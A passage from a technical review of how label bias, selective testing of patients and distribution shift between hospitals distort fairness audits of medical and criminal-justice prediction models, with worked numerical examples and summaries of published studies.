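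Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS controversy. They treated the arrest records of Black defendants as accurate and assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. This assumption has some basis for drug crimes, since surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. Compared with the rates for Black defendants, both had appeared to favor white defendants.

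The true gap in false positive rates could be smaller than it looked only if COMPAS rated less than 23% of the hidden white reoffenders as high-risk. The gap in false negative rates could be smaller only if it rated more than 52% of them as high-risk. Both cannot be true, so at least one gap must be as large as it appeared or larger, and in this case the analysis of label errors strengthened the finding of disparity.

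The bounds assume, for simplicity, that no label wrongly records a case and that one group's labels are entirely correct. Fogliato and colleagues show how to drop the second assumption. If 2% of each group in the medical example were hidden patients, the true gap could be up to 9 points in either direction.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) generalized the method in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a diagram of which variables influence which, sets a limit on how strong each bias can be, and adds anything else known about the data. Software then searches for the largest and smallest disparity consistent with those assumptions and the audit's results. Their version reproduces the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues and extends them to several biases at once, including bias from people missing from the data.

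They applied it to 14 standard fairness datasets, from fields such as lending, criminal justice and hiring, and found that even minor biases could make the range too wide to be informative. Predictive parity, which compares the share of flagged people in each group who really have the condition, was the most fragile measure. Demographic parity was the most robust, but only because it ignores the labels, so an auditor who switched to it would not be measuring whether the model finds ill people.

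### Tests against clean labels

Sensitivity bounds show how much biased labels could distort a fairness audit. To measure the actual distortion, researchers need data with both biased and correct labels, which is rare.

One such dataset describes 856 students, including how much they studied and drank, and records whether each passed an exam. Lenders and Calders (2023) primed annotators, then showed them the descriptions and asked them to predict who had passed. The priming produced labels biased against male students, and the exam results serve as the clean labels. The bias comes from real human judgments, although the researchers deliberately induced it.

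*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to test a debiasing method that models the label errors. A network predicts the true label, a small program converts the prediction into the label a biased annotator would probably have given, and training compares that output with the biased labels. After training, the developers use the network without the program.

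This network predicted the exam results better than the models from the standard debiasing methods did, and the difference between the sexes in its predicted pass rates was close to the real one. The standard methods wrongly appeared better when the models were judged by the annotators' labels. A developer with only those biased labels would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

Adriaensen and colleagues gave the method an advantage by using the clean labels to set the rate of label errors. In experiments on synthetic data with an error rate of 30%, the method worked best when they supplied the correct rate, but small mistakes in that rate made little difference. Estimates are harder for rare cases. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam, and the method did better on the real data when the researchers assumed that annotators never passed a failing student.

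In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline objects in images. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. In a collection of 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the reference outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. They kept the original outlines, so they could calculate both the recorded gap between women's and men's scores and the true one.

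When Parikh and colleagues shrank 75% of the women's outlines rather than 50%, the recorded gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. The likely reason is that the network learned to draw the shrunken outlines and so agreed with them more often. They call this the "biased ruler" effect. The recorded gap can also be too large. When they enlarged half of the women's outlines instead, the recorded gap was 8.3 points, but the true gap was 1.7.

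After the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines in the face images, eight standard methods for debiasing or handling noisy labels left a true gap of 5.5 to 6.7 points, no better than ordinary training. The same methods helped more on photographs of skin lesions, where the researchers had given half of the darker-skinned patients looser outlines. They reduced the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 15, but average performance fell slightly.

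The researchers' own method learns each group's outlining style, then applies the style of the group with better labels to everyone. It reduced the gap to 0.5 points for the faces and to about 7 for the skin lesions. Someone first has to identify the group with better labels, and when software did this for the faces, the gap fell only to 4.2 points.

Label bias can also make a gap appear where none exists. Mishra and Gorana (2021) discovered this by accident in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, when they audited speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft using recordings of 112 students in India who spoke English as a second language. At first, the systems seemed to perform much worse for rural students. But the freelance transcribers, who were from cities, had corrected the rural students' grammar, even after the researchers told them not to. When the software transcribed what the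 students actually said, the audit counted errors. The difference disappeared once the researchers corrected the transcripts.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A label can be accurate and still hide a disparity if it measures the wrong thing. In a well-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems widely used to choose patients for extra care. Favier and colleagues write that Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* adds that Black patients are less likely to seek or receive care, and that such algorithms affect decisions about tens of millions of patients.

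Suppose a health program accepts anyone whose predicted costs exceed $10,000 a year. Two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $12,000 of care and the other, from a group with less access to doctors, will receive $9,000. If a model predicts both costs perfectly, the program will accept only the first patient. An audit that compares predictions with actual costs would find no errors in either group. Checking the bills would not reveal the disparity either, because they are correct.

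To find the problem, an auditor needs a second measure that is closer to the real goal. Obermeyer and colleagues compared how sick Black and white patients were at the same score. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* adapts this approach by comparing the "no finding" score with whether patients died in the hospital and how long they stayed. Calibration against the recorded labels did not differ significantly between groups. But among patients with the same score, those whose recorded ethnicity was "Other" died more often and tended to stay longer. Outcomes at the same score also differed by age.

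This is a warning sign but not proof that the labels are biased. Hospitals may treat older patients differently, which would affect how long they stay even if every X-ray label were correct. Length of stay and death also depend on much more than the disease in a chest X-ray. An auditor who uses a second proxy has to check whether its relationship to illness also varies between groups.

### Getting better labels

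Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabeling the most effective remedy for systematic underdiagnosis in the records, and possibly the only one. Relabeling a whole dataset is expensive, but an audit may need only a sample of patients, and it matters which patients are chosen.

The auditor must recheck a sample of patients labeled healthy by both the model and the records, as well as cases where the two differ. In the opening example, a doctor who re-examined the perfect model's 50 recorded false positives would find that all 50 patients were ill, and the apparent gap would vanish. But the model that reproduces the records always matches them, so rechecking only the differences would reveal none of its errors.

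In group B, 50 of those 850 patients are ill. A random sample of 50 from the 850 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one ill patient, which would be enough to reveal that the records are unreliable. Estimating the share who are ill requires a larger sample. A sample of 400 would contain about 24 ill patients and give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 8%, which the auditor could use to set α in the bounds above.

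Adriaensen and colleagues calculate the number of truly ill patients needed to estimate the share that the records hide. For an error of at most ε with confidence γ, the number is

n ≥ ln[2/(1 − γ)] / (2ε²)

Estimating the share to within 10 points with 95% confidence requires about 184 ill patients from the affected group, or about 920 people if a fifth of the group is ill. The formula is conservative because it holds for any true share. If the share is about 25%, the usual approximation gives 72 ill patients.

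The second reader also needs better information than the first one had. Rereading the reports can correct the software's mistakes, but finding diseases the radiologist overlooked requires looking at the images. Even a perfect reader will miss a disease that doesn't show up on an X-ray.

Using several annotators helps when their mistakes are independent. If three doctors each miss a random 25% of group B's ill patients, a majority vote misses about 16%. If all three learned to recognize a disease from pictures of group A, they may overlook the same patients in group B, in which case the vote would still miss 25%. Their agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they are. Mishra and Gorana's transcribers show how a shared background can lead people to make the same kind of mistake.

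Parikh and colleagues offer a less laborious way to decide which labels to check. They train a model on four-fifths of the images, apply it to the rest, and repeat until every image has a prediction. They then count a pixel as a suspected error if the model's confident prediction differs from the label. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% when they shrank none of the women's outlines, 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of them, and 15.0% when they shrank half. The rate for men stayed around 3%.

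The signal weakened when the researchers shrank every woman's outline, because the model had learned the errors. On the skin images, before they changed any labels, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The gap could mean that the darker-skin images had worse labels or were harder. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels an expert should check, but a low suspected error rate does not show that the labels are sound.

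Confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results, depend less on the judgment of whoever read the image. A biopsy can show that a mole was malignant even if every dermatologist thought it harmless. Outcomes are the strongest of these remedies when they measure the condition itself. They are weaker when they also depend on the care a patient received, as cost and length of stay do. Outcomes are available only for patients who were tested or followed up.

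## How untested and unrecorded patients distort the audit

When doctors order a diagnostic test for only some patients, researchers can leave the untested patients out of the dataset or record them as healthy, but either choice can hide a disparity.

### Leaving untested patients out

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 ill patients, half with mild disease and half with severe. A model finds 60% of the mild cases and all of the severe ones, so its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Doctors test all of A's patients, but in B they test only the severely ill. The audit therefore covers all 200 ill patients in A but only the 100 severe cases in B, and it shows a true positive rate of 80% for A and 100% for B.

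A developer who trusts this result will conclude that the model favors B. The developer would then naturally raise B's threshold until the rate among tested patients falls to 80%, but the new threshold also applies to mild cases. Suppose the model now detects only 40% of those.

| | Mild cases found (of 100) | Severe cases found (of 100) | Rate in the audit | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
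| Group B, original model | 60 | 100 | 100% | 80% |
| Group B, debiased model | 40 | 80 | 80% | 60% |

The debiased model passes with a measured gap of zero and a true gap of 20 points, which the debiasing itself created.

The direction of the error depends on whom doctors test. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) describes a simulation of a perfectly calibrated model with a true positive rate of 75%. The rate appeared to be 85% when patients who were easy to classify were more likely to have a recorded label, and 63% when the hard cases were more likely to have one. Two groups with the same true positive rate could therefore appear 22 points apart solely because doctors tested them differently.

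Some measures stay accurate under some kinds of selection. In the same simulations, when selection depended only on the patient's features, calibration stayed correct but the error rates did not. When selection depended only on whether the patient was ill, the reverse happened. The true positive rate stayed at 75%, but the share of flagged patients who were ill was measured at 61% or 86% instead of 75%, and the model looked miscalibrated. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how doctors chose patients before deciding which measure to rely on.

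Selective testing can also make an audit of true positive rates completely uninformative. If a hospital tests only the patients its model flags, the measured true positive rate is 100% in every group, because every confirmed case is one the model flagged. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* for decisions such as loans, where the lender learns whether someone repays only after approving them. The gap between groups in true positive rates is always zero among approved applicants, whatever it is among all applicants.

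### Residual unfairness

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows when debiasing on data that leaves some people out makes a group worse off. In the paper's model, Z = 1 means a person is in the labeled dataset, and T = 1 means the person belongs to the deployment population. A developer can equalize true positive rates among people with Z = 1, but the model is fair only if the rates are equal among people with T = 1. Residual unfairness is the gap that remains in the deployment population.

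For each group, let F_Z(θ) be the share of ill people in the dataset whom the model misses at threshold θ, and F_T(θ) the same share in the deployment population. Let Δ(θ) = F_Z(θ) − F_T(θ). If the developer has chosen thresholds θ_A and θ_B that equalize the rates in the dataset, then

true gap between A and B = Δ_A(θ_A) − Δ_B(θ_B)

In the example, the audit is accurate for group A, so Δ_A is zero. The debiased model misses 20% of B's tested ill patients but 40% of all B's ill patients, so Δ_B is −20 points and the true gap is 20 points.

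Kallus and Zhou call the condition that produces such gaps "disparate benefit of the doubt". In their main example, a bank has approved people in group A with modest credit scores but required excellent scores from group B. Creditworthy people from A who appear in the bank's records then have lower scores than creditworthy people from A in general, while creditworthy people from B who appear there have higher scores than those from B in general. Kallus and Zhou prove that under this condition, equalizing true positive rates on the bank's records never disadvantages A relative to B, and for at least one choice of thresholds it disadvantages B. The condition still holds if the records are representative for one of the groups, as they are for A in the medical example, where doctors gave the benefit of the doubt to mildly ill patients from A but not to those from B.

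A bank that wants its loans repaid will usually prefer high scorers from both groups, which breaks this condition. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove a weaker version, in which selection raises scores in both groups but more in B. If Δ_A(θ) exceeds Δ_B(θ′) for every pair of thresholds in some range, any model that equalizes the rates with thresholds in that range disadvantages B. In their simulated loan data, this result applied to every such model with a true positive rate between 58% and 95% in the records.

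Kallus and Zhou also studied Stop, Question and Frisk, a program in which New York police stopped and searched pedestrians. The police records show whether a search found a weapon, but contain nothing about people officers never stopped. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to decide whom to search, and set a threshold for each racial group so that the model targeted the same share of innocent people in each. They then estimated that share for the city's whole population.

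| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police data | Innocent people wrongly targeted, estimate for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Requiring equalized odds instead reduced the spread in the city from 9 points to 7, but did not remove it.

The city figures depend on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops so that race and police precinct matched the city's population, and assumed that stopped people otherwise resembled other residents of the same race and precinct. But the model's inputs included the officers' reasons for suspicion, and the people officers stop probably look more suspicious to them than their neighbors do. The study is good evidence that differences in where and whom the police stop can reopen a gap that debiasing had closed, but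 the exact percentages are much less certain.

### Recording untested patients as healthy

Medical researchers often keep untested patients in the data and label them negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might apply to just a small share of the hospital's patients. Some disease definitions also classify untested patients as negative. For example, researchers often define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by criteria that include a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as not having sepsis.

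Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analyze what happens when doctors test one group less than another, which they call disparate censorship. In their causal model, a patient's features X and group A both influence whether a doctor orders a test, T. The recorded label is then

recorded label = Y × T

Chang and colleagues assume that tests are accurate, so a patient is recorded as ill only if the patient is ill (Y = 1) and a doctor ordered the test (T = 1). Different testing rates can be harmless if one group is healthier, so they define a group as undertested when its patients are less likely to be tested than patients in another group with the same risk.

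Suppose that the records in the earlier example list B's 100 untested mild cases as healthy. Each group also has 800 well patients, of whom the original model flags 80. In group A, the false positive rate is 10%. In group B, the 60 mild cases that the model correctly flags count as false alarms, so the recorded rate is 140/900, or 15.6%. The recorded true positive rate for B is still 100%. By both measures, the model appears to flag people in B too readily, so the developer now has two reasons to raise B's threshold, which would make the model miss more of B's patients. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will also learn to classify mild cases in B as healthy.

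However, undertesting does not always create a gap. Chang and colleagues proved a result about this gap for models trained on such labels, using two measures of ranking. The first is the difference in AUC between groups. The second compares how often the model ranks an ill patient from group A above a well patient from group B with how often it ranks an ill patient from group B above a well patient from group A.

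| How the groups differ | When the ranking gap vanishes | When a gap can appear |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in features, or in risk for the same features | Always, even with undertesting | Never |
| Different features, but the same risk for the same features | Doctors undertest only the lower-risk group, or miss no ill patients | Doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss ill patients |
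| Same features, but different risks | Within each group, the signs that prompt a test match the signs of disease | The signs that prompt a test differ from the signs of disease |

Heart attacks illustrate the last row, because women's symptoms can differ from men's. If doctors order tests based on symptoms typical of men, some of the women at highest risk will go untested, and the model will learn to rank their risk as low.

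In simulations with ten features per patient, undertesting the higher-risk group steadily widened both gaps. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, and the difference in AUC never exceeded 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The higher-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so undertesting it makes far more labels wrong.

The proofs assume that the features perfectly determine who is ill and that doctors test everyone above some level of risk, plus a small random share of the rest. Chang and colleagues expect real testing to fit this only partly. Their measures also depend on the order of the scores, not their size. Label bias can lower all of B's scores without changing their order, so the conditions in the table don't guarantee equal opportunity.

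### How unequal testing is in practice

Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, and found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to get several common tests. That comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) adjusted for illness severity in emergency visits in Boston and at a second hospital in Michigan. They paired Black and white patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of how urgently a patient needs care).

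Before matching, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients at the Boston hospital had a complete blood count, a difference of 9.1 points. Matching reduced the difference to 1.7 points. White patients also had slightly more metabolic panels and blood cultures, but Black patients had more tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The results in Michigan were similar. Most of the raw difference therefore reflected who came to the emergency department and why. After matching, which group was tested more depended on the test.

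A small difference in testing rates can matter when a test is rare. In Boston, 10.3% of matched white patients and 9.5% of matched Black patients had a blood culture. If the extra cultures among white patients found infections as often as the others did, the records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients than among equally ill white patients. The study could not establish whether doctors were testing one group too little or the other too much. If the extra cultures went to people who were well, the lower testing rate among Black patients would not have left any infections unrecorded.

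### Estimating the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a training method for these conditions, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It starts with two models. One predicts illness and learns at first only from tested patients. The other estimates t̂, the probability that a doctor would test a patient with given features from a given group. DCEM then alternates between two steps:

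1. It gives each patient a working label Q. For tested patients, Q is the test result. For untested patients, it is the first model's current estimate of their risk.
2. It retrains the first model on everyone by minimizing L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(recorded label, ŷ × t̂), where ŷ is the new risk estimate and L is a penalty for predictions far from the label.

The first term keeps the new estimate close to the working label. The second term lowers the estimate for untested patients, whose recorded label is 0, and lowers it more when t̂ is high. Suppose an untested patient has an estimated risk of 50%. The estimate stays near 50% if doctors almost never test such patients, but the best value in the next round is about 35% if they test 90% of them. The second term therefore offsets ordinary training's tendency to give high scores to the kinds of people doctors test often.

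Chang and Wiens tried DCEM on simulated patients, only a quarter of whom had been tested. One group was half as likely as the other to be ill but twice as likely to be tested. They measured the ROC gap, the area between the two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate.

| Training method | Median AUC | Median ROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untested patients recorded as healthy | 0.657 | Larger than DCEM's |
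| Tested patients only | 0.815 | Larger than DCEM's |
| SELF, a method that filters out doubtful labels | 0.677 | 0.034 |
| DCEM | 0.787 | 0.030 |

DCEM had the smallest gap, but discarding the untested patients gave a more accurate model. DCEM's clearer advantage was its reliability across simulated diseases, where its worst ROC gap was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for the next-best method.

They also used 5,301 real hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true, then hid some of them according to invented testing policies. DCEM had the best median AUC of the methods, 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses, though neither figure is good. Its ROC gap was 0.105, and three other methods had smaller gaps. One of those three had an AUC of 0.342, far worse than guessing, so its small gap did not make it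 useful.

Chang and Wiens could make these comparisons only because they had the hidden labels, which a hospital does not have for real untested patients.

An auditor could use software to fill in the missing labels before running the audit. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on both the share of labels that are missing and the quality of the software. Suppose a hospital tests only flagged patients, and the software underestimates the share of ill people among untested patients by 10 percentage points in both groups. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A are untested, the audit overstates the model's accuracy by 6 points in B and 2 points in A. This changes the measured gap by 4 points, even though the software is equally wrong about both groups.

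### Reweighting the tested patients

The standard statistical correction counts each tested patient more than once, to stand in for similar patients whom doctors did not test. Kallus and Zhou use the weight

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | x, a) / P(Z = 1 | x, a)

for a person with features x in group a. If the deployment population is everyone in the hospital's records, the top of the fraction is 1, and the weight is one divided by the probability of being tested. The estimated true positive rate in a group is then

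total weight of ill patients whom the model flagged / total weight of all ill patients

where both totals cover only tested patients.

Suppose doctors had tested all 100 of group B's severe cases and 20 of its 100 mild ones, and the original model had flagged all the severe cases and 12 of the 20 mild ones. The unweighted rate is 112/120, or 93%. The mild cases had a 20% chance of being tested, so each tested one gets a weight of 5, while each severe case gets a weight of 1. The weighted rate is (12 × 5 + 100) / (20 × 5 + 100), or the correct 80%. In Corbin and colleagues' simulations, weights based on the true selection probabilities also restored the correct rate of 75% every time.

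To calculate such weights, an auditor also needs records of the untested patients. People who never reached the hospital are not in its records, so the auditor has to find a separate description of the population, as Kallus and Zhou did with survey data for New York.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the correction for testing with one for a different population:

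w(x) = [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × [1 / P(tested | x)]

If a type of patient is twice as common in the new population and doctors tested half of such patients in the old one, each tested patient of that type gets a weight of 4. Ulichney and Coston add a model of the expected error for each type of patient, which makes the estimate more stable. On eICU, a database of intensive-care records, their method estimated a model's true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

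Their result rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, testing is unrelated to illness.
- The same features carry the same risk in both populations.
- Every type of patient has some chance of being tested.
- The original data include every type of patient found in the new population, in sufficient numbers.

Ulichney and Coston point out that the data cannot test the first two assumptions and can only partly test the third.

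### When doctors act on facts missing from the records

The first assumption fails if doctors choose which patients to test using information that nobody wrote down. Suppose B's doctors judged severity by talking to patients, and the records don't distinguish mild cases from severe ones. The auditor would have to give all of B's tested patients the same weight, and the estimate would stay at 93%.

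Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe a medical case with much larger errors. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The 42,671 untested patients had no such label, so the researchers substituted serious heart events within 30 days. For these patients the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that those with higher scores tended to be at lower risk. Part of the drop could come from the change of outcome, but the scores also ranked patients worse than chance for death within 30 days.

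Doctors usually catheterize a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, so among catheterized patients, a normal-looking ECG can be a sign of disease.

Schubert and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation. Its settings imply that among tested patients, 75% of those with the most normal ECGs are ill, compared with 56% of those with the most abnormal ones. Among untested patients, the figures are 14% and 56%. A model that perfectly learned the pattern in tested patients had an AUC of only 0.378 among the untested. Reweighting the training data by the probability of a test given the ECG did not change this, but weights that also used the doctors' other information raised the AUC to 0.638. The simulation applied these weights in training and compared tested with untested patients,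 not demographic groups. But an auditor who calculates weights from the same incomplete records will have the same problem, and it will distort the measured gap between demographic groups if doctors rely on unrecorded information more often in one group.

### When some patients are never tested

Reweighting also becomes unreliable as the chance of a test approaches zero. If doctors had tested only 2 of group B's 100 mild cases, each tested case would have a weight of 50. The estimated true positive rate would be 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether the model had flagged neither, one or both. If doctors tested no mild cases, as in the original example, there are none to reweight. DCEM also cannot learn about people whom doctors never test.

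An auditor can then calculate only a range, as with unknown label errors. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any model could achieve. The data determine a single answer if testing is unrelated to illness among people with the same features and everyone has a reasonable chance of being tested. Without assuming anything about how people were selected, an auditor can narrow the answer only to a set of possibilities.

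Suppose the auditor in the example knows that doctors missed as many of B's ill patients as they found, but not which ones. The debiased model flagged 80 of the 100 tested cases in B. Its true positive rate there could be as low as 40%, if it missed all the untested cases, or as high as 90%, if it flagged them all. The rate in A is 80%, so the true gap could be anywhere from 40 points against B to 10 points in its favor. To narrow that range, the hospital would have to test some of the patients its doctors now leave untested, preferably chosen at random so that the auditor knows each patient's chance of selection.

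## What happens to fairness at another hospital

Hospitals often install models that developers trained and tested elsewhere. Even if the developers' hospital had tested every patient and recorded every diagnosis correctly, an audit there would measure fairness only for its own patients. The new hospital may treat different people, use different scanners or record disease differently. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any such difference between the audit data and the data the model receives in use.

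### How a shift changes the gap

| What differs between the hospitals | Example | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | More of group B's ill patients have mild disease | B's true positive rate falls if mild cases are harder to find |
| Prevalence | The illness is more common in group B | The model flags more of B, but error rates can stay the same |
| Image appearance | A different scanner produces darker X-rays | Error rates can change, and by more in one group |
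| Labeling practice | Doctors record borderline cases as ill | The measured gap changes even if the model's predictions do not |

The model in the earlier example of selective testing detects 60% of mild cases and all severe ones. When half of the ill patients in each group have mild disease, its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. At a hospital where 80% of B's ill patients have mild disease, the rate for B is 68%. If A's patients are the same as before, the rates now differ by 12 points, even though the model still detects mild cases equally often in both groups.

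A change in prevalence can create a demographic parity gap even if the true and false positive rates stay the same. Suppose a model flags 85% of ill patients and 10% of well ones in both groups, A and B, and 10% of each group is ill. It flags 17.5% of each group, and 49% of the people it flags are ill. If the illness is twice as common in B at the new hospital, the model flags 25% of B, and 68% of those people are ill. The demographic parity gap grows from zero to 7.5 points.

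*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that equalized odds carries over exactly in such cases if each group's ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do its well patients. Real changes in prevalence often break this condition. If the illness is more common in B because the new hospital is a referral center for advanced disease, the ill patients there are also sicker.

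Differences in how hospitals label illness can create a measured gap between groups. Suppose the model detects 80 of 100 ill patients in each of groups A and B. The new hospital also records 50 borderline cases in B as ill, and the model flags 10 of them. The measured detection rate for B is then 90/150, or 60%, compared with 80% for A. Whether this 20-point gap is real depends on whether those 50 people needed treatment.

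Several of these shifts usually occur together. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared six public collections of chest X-rays. The share of images labeled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 3.4% in the Boston collection, 8.7% in the one from Stanford, 0.3% in one from Alicante, Spain, and 4.7% and 28.4% in two from Bethesda, Maryland. Differences this large must partly reflect how people assembled and labeled the collections. The images themselves also showed statistically significant differences.

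Whatever the cause, the new gap depends on how much the shift changes the model's performance in each group. Yang and colleagues write this as an identity, where L(g, D) is a measure such as the false positive rate for group g in dataset D:

L(g₁, new) − L(g₂, new) = [L(g₁, home) − L(g₂, home)] + [L(g₂, home) − L(g₂, new)] − [L(g₁, home) − L(g₁, new)]

In words, the gap at the new hospital is the gap at home plus the change in group 1 minus the change in group 2. Their example is a model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no disease. Its false positives are ill patients whom it calls healthy. At Stanford, the gap between women and men was −0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. On the Boston X-rays the gap was 3.2 points, with women worse off. The false positive rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0, slightly less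 than the reported gap.)

Debiasing at Stanford could not have helped much, because there was almost no gap there to remove. The formula shows that the model got worse for everyone and much worse for women, but not why. A different mix of diseases, a different scanner or a different labeling rule could produce the same numbers.

### Fairness at home and away

To test whether debiasing still works after such a move, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. They covered four tasks: detecting "no finding", an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and a collapsed lung. For each task, they tried to make the models fair by age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. They used six training algorithms, with 12 settings for each and three runs per setting.

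One of the six algorithms was ordinary training. Two gave more weight to small or badly served groups, and two used an adversary to hide the patient's group. The sixth averaged the network's weights during training, which often helps a model perform better on new data. The researchers measured gaps in underdiagnosis, using false positive rates for "no finding" and false negative rates for the diseases. They compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

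On held-out Boston images, ordinary models had gaps as large as 30 points by age. For an enlarged heart, the gap between the oldest and youngest patients was about 20 points, and some debiased models closed it with a similar AUC. Debiasing also worked on a collection of eye images, where the false negative rates of two age groups had differed by 43 points. However, for "no finding", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex.

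Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on a combined set of the other five collections, from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi. Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps outside. The correlation was negative in five pairs, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more pairs it was positive but below 0.5.

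The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. A developer with only the Boston results could not have told which of these situations applied.

A correlation of 0.98 shows only that the ranking of the models carries over to the new hospital, not that their gaps stay small. If every model's gap were 10 points larger there, the correlation between the two sets of gaps would be perfect.

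All eight pairs that involve race rely on data from one outside hospital, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record race. Yang and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each dataset. A hospital that buys a finished model may have to keep the threshold it came with, and its fairness gap could then be larger or smaller than theirs.

Later evidence is thin because few developers test a debiased model at a second site. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) appraised 16 studies published from 2018 to 2024. According to its table, four had full external validation, one had partial validation and 11 had none. Only one of the four, a study on outlining skin lesions, compared patients by a demographic trait, skin color. The other three addressed differences between hospitals, laboratory stains or surgeons.

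The pattern is similar in prenatal care. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. In the 27 that tested a model at an outside center, accuracy there was lower by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven studies audited fairness, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance or confirmed a debiasing method on new patients.

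The studies that did use outside data had mixed results. *FairGen* (2026), a method for creating synthetic medical training images, remained competitive in accuracy on three outside collections, one of them drawn from MIMIC-CXR. Its fairness results were better on some measures than on others, and the researchers do not treat them as clinical validation. The chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to checking Yang's central finding. Among the same models, significant racial differences in false alarms were about twice as common at one hospital as at the other.

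Retraining may not solve the problem either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* took an existing model for predicting prolonged opioid use and tested it in the US veterans' health system. Retraining raised the model's AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, people with earlier exposure to opioids and people with several serious illnesses.

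### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

If the home gap is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose among models. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only home data. They first discarded models whose AUC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. Each rule then picked one of the remaining models, and the researchers compared its gap on outside data with the smallest outside gap among those models. They repeated this for 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute.

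On average, picking the model whose internal features revealed the least about the patient's group gave fairer results at other hospitals than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at the home hospital. The researchers measured how much the features revealed by freezing them and training a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. Among the six training algorithms, the adversarial method DANN, which penalizes a network for encoding the group, had the smallest average gap on outside data.

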